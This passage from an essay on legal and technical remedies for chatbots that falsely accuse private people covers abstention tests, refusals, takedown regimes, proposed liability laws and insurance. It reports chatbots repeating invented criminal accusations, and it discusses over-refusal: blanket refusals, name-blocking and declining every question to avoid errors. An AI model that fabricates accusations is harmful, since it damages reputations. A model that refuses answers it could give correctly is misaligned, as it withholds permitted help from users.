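Checking an answer against its sources before showing it makes a model more truthful and loses almost no good answers. This check would probably have caught the accusations in the AI Overviews about the Munich publishers and James Keene, since the linked pages didn't contain them. It helps less when there are no sources about a person, and it can't catch an error that is in the source itself.

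#### Declining when unsure

Abstention is calibrated when the model declines the questions it would probably get wrong and answers the rest. Kalai and colleagues tested a crude version on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the user got the first answer, and otherwise the model declined. The published scores imply these results without and with the check:

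| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed more errors than correct answers in all four models. It lowered GPT-5's error rate by 30 percentage points and its rate of correct answers by 7 points. Across the models, between a fifth and a third of the additional refusals replaced correct answers.

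Generating two answers and comparing them lowers every model's score on a test that counts only correct answers. But this check improves all four models' scores once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little over half the reward for a right one. If developers now face almost no penalty for wrong answers about private people, even modest liability could make a check like this worthwhile, despite the extra computing. It would still miss false accusations that a model repeats consistently, as Meta's chatbot allegedly did with the claim that Robby Starbuck joined the Capitol riot.

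Developers have already reduced hallucination a lot without losing many lawsuits. Artificial Analysis (2025) found in November that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The Decoder reported that when Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the test between the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

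No American court is known to have awarded damages for a false output, so damages can't explain much of the improvement. Developers have probably responded more to customers who want reliable answers and to a public ranking that penalises errors. These pressures may protect private people less, because the ranking tests subjects such as law, health and software, and customers seldom notice an error about a stranger.

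#### Refusing to discuss private people

A blanket refusal to answer questions about private people blocks correct answers as well as false ones, so the model answers fewer questions without becoming more accurate. There is still a decent case for it, because models have little reliable information about private people and refusing also protects their privacy. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit by barring the model from attributing a crime to a private person unless it can link to a source that reported it.

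#### Blocking names

Blocking a name is the bluntest response, since it also stops the model from discussing other people with that name. A refusal can make the person look suspicious. If a chatbot will discuss every job applicant except one, the employer may wonder whether that applicant did something wrong.

#### More warnings

Extra warnings change nothing about the outputs. At best they make readers more careful.

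### Over-removal when someone complains

A company that faces liability for leaving a statement up but none for removing a true one has a reason to remove too much. Websites and internet providers have worked under similar rules for decades, mostly in copyright, and several researchers have tested how they respond.

In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom used ten internet providers to put online a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli that was long out of copyright. It then complained to the providers from a free email account, in the name of an invented society claiming to hold the rights. Seven took the text down. In 2011 a researcher for India's Centre for Internet and Society sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven companies, and six removed more than the law required.

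In 2016, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a much larger study of genuine complaints. They examined a sample from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that wasn't the work in question. Another 28% or so raised other doubts, such as whether the use was lawful. These figures don't measure how often Google complied, but a company that handles millions of requests can't examine each one carefully.

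Chatbot developers would also be tempted to suppress statements that people complain about, and their mistakes would be harder to notice. A suppressed output has no author who might object, as a deleted article does, and users don't know which answer they would have received. However, removing an output does less damage than removing an article, because the original sources stay online. People with something true to hide would gain the most from abusing the system. For example, a contractor with a real fraud conviction could tell the developer that the model invented it.

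### The main proposals

#### Notice and correction

One approach would require a developer to offer a complaints channel and correct false statements within a fixed time. The developer would owe damages only if it failed to do so. European data law already contains much of this approach, and Volokh's notice-based proposal would reach a similar result in American courts. The approach costs little to run and targets statements that someone has identified as false.

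The best objection to it is that developers would not be liable for the first accusation, so the bookkeeper would get a correction but no compensation for her lost job. Over-removal is a lesser problem, which lawmakers can reduce by requiring complainants to provide evidence and limiting the block to the disputed accusation.

#### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue for a much broader duty, which would require developers to align their models better with the truth through open, democratic processes. They find that existing European law imposes only limited duties of truth, confined to particular sectors. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning answers that sound helpful and confident but contain inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They expect these errors to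 degrade science, education and public knowledge as they accumulate, even though each may be minor.

A duty of truth would cover errors that hurt nobody's reputation, which defamation law does not cover. It would add less for statements about people in Europe, because the accuracy principle in data protection law already works as a partial duty of truth for personal data.

The best objection to liability and correction duties is that somebody has to decide what is true. This is easy for an invented conviction but much harder for a disputed account of a politician's record, and a government could use the power to decide against answers it dislikes. Developers can also meet a simple duty not to state falsehoods by making their models answer very little. Both problems are smaller if the law requires developers to test their models, cite sources and correct errors, and leaves courts to decide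 whether individual claims are false.

#### A safe harbour for good practice

A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they take specified precautions, such as checking accusations against sources and answering complaints promptly. In the worked example, it could spare a careful developer most of the legal fees that made refusing to answer cheaper than checking accusations.

New Jersey's bill A5090 would impose a $20,000 civil penalty per violation but excuse companies that made reasonable efforts at prevention, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. The bill concerns specified harmful conduct, including offences involving children, and not defamation specifically.

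The main danger is that the list of precautions will become outdated and that the largest companies will write it. Dickinson (2026) makes this argument against technology-specific statutes in general in *Law Proofing the Future*, reasoning that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that well-organised companies shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that the rules stay in force after they stop making sense. Dickinson would leave the problem to ordinary defamation law, including claims over defective design.

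His warning about outdated rules is convincing, since a list of safeguards written in 2023 might have treated a general disclaimer as good practice. But leaving the question to courts is slow, because the leading cases against Google may end without settling which safeguards a careful developer needs.

#### Disclosure of error rates

The law could require developers to publish how often their models make false statements about people. This would help customers choose between models and give claimants the evidence of normal practice that Mark Walters lacked in his case against OpenAI.

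Disclosed error rates would mean little without a common test, because developers currently count different things and a model can avoid all errors by declining every question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that nobody has a framework for handling such trade-offs. A useful disclosure rule would therefore require developers to report at least how often a model falsely accuses private people and how often it withholds a true answer about them, measured on the same questions. Companies would resist, partly because claimants could quote the false-accusation rate in court.

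### The free-speech objection

In the United States, each of these proposals has to comply with the First Amendment. In Smith v. California (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller would tend to sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. A developer strictly liable for every false statement might likewise let its model discuss only people whose records it had checked.

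If courts accept the James Madison Institute's argument that choosing guardrails is expression, a law requiring a particular guardrail would directly regulate the developer's speech. Bambauer points out in *Negligent AI Speech* that people have always carelessly given each other a great deal of bad advice and wrong information. American law leaves most of it unpunished, so a general duty of truth for chatbots would be a sharp break. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), a case about a man who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court held that the government can't ban a lie merely because it is a lie.

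The free-speech objection is much weaker against narrower rules. Strict liability and a broad duty of truth would probably fail constitutional review in the United States, at least for matters of public concern, but liability after notice and negligence claims by private people fit existing law fairly well. Defamation has never had full constitutional protection, and a developer doesn't suppress anyone's opinion by blocking a made-up criminal conviction once it has proof that the conviction never happened.

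### Whether new laws and insurance cover reputation

Lawmakers are making it easier to sue over AI in general, but much of this activity is about physical and psychological injury.

#### American bills

New Jersey's A5607, introduced in October 2026, would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. Written testimony from EPIC, one of the consumer and privacy groups behind the bill's model text, lists "reputational injuries" among the harms chatbots cause. But the bill, as Giella quotes it, would require providers to ensure that chatbots do not cause "injury to a user", and the person a chatbot defames is usually not the user. Read literally, the bill might protect Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who asked about himself, but not the bookkeeper, whose potential employer asked about them. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

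Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft CLAIM Act in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Someone a chatbot falsely accuses is a third party, but Wu describes the draft as covering harm that developers' agents cause, and it isn't clear that a false statement would count. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, comes closer to covering false statements because its definition of harm includes reputational injury.

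Goldberg thinks a few large judgments against AI companies could also bring them protection similar to Section 230. He recalls that in 1995 a hint of liability for internet companies was enough to get that law through Congress. He worries more about too little liability for AI companies than too much.

#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product.

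The Directive won't help most people in the bookkeeper's position. It compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, but not damage to reputation. Under its preamble, purely economic loss and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, so she could recover nothing for the lost job.

If a model's false accusation caused someone a diagnosed depression, they could try to claim for it under EU product liability law, but they would have to show that a false sentence makes the software defective. An Austrian case suggests this would be difficult. A newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A case about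 an AI model might be decided differently, because the ruling interpreted the previous product liability directive and software does more to produce an error than paper does. But the new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product.

The European Commission had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide blame for harm by AI, suggests another reform, which would let a victim collect the full damages from any negligent company or user involved, so that one defendant's bankruptcy wouldn't leave the victim short. According to the paper, this should make companies invest more in alignment and insurance, though it could slow down smaller developers. The bookkeeper would benefit if, for example, a small recruitment firm had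 built its product on a large company's model.

#### Insurance

Business liability policies in the United States usually cover libel and slander under the heading "personal and advertising injury". Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. One version excludes this harm only from the personal and advertising injury cover, the part that would apply to a claim over a false accusation.

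These clauses matter most to companies that build on someone else's model. Standard policies already exclude libel claims against businesses in publishing or internet search, so a large developer has to buy specialist insurance or pay claims itself. A local news site or a recruitment firm may have assumed that its general policy would cover defamation by its chatbot.

Without liability insurance, a small company's safest choice is to stop its chatbot from discussing people at all. An insurer could instead encourage safeguards by charging less if the company tests its product on questions about private people and checks accusations against sources, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. To set that discount, the insurer would need to know how often each model makes false accusations, and nobody publishes that figure.
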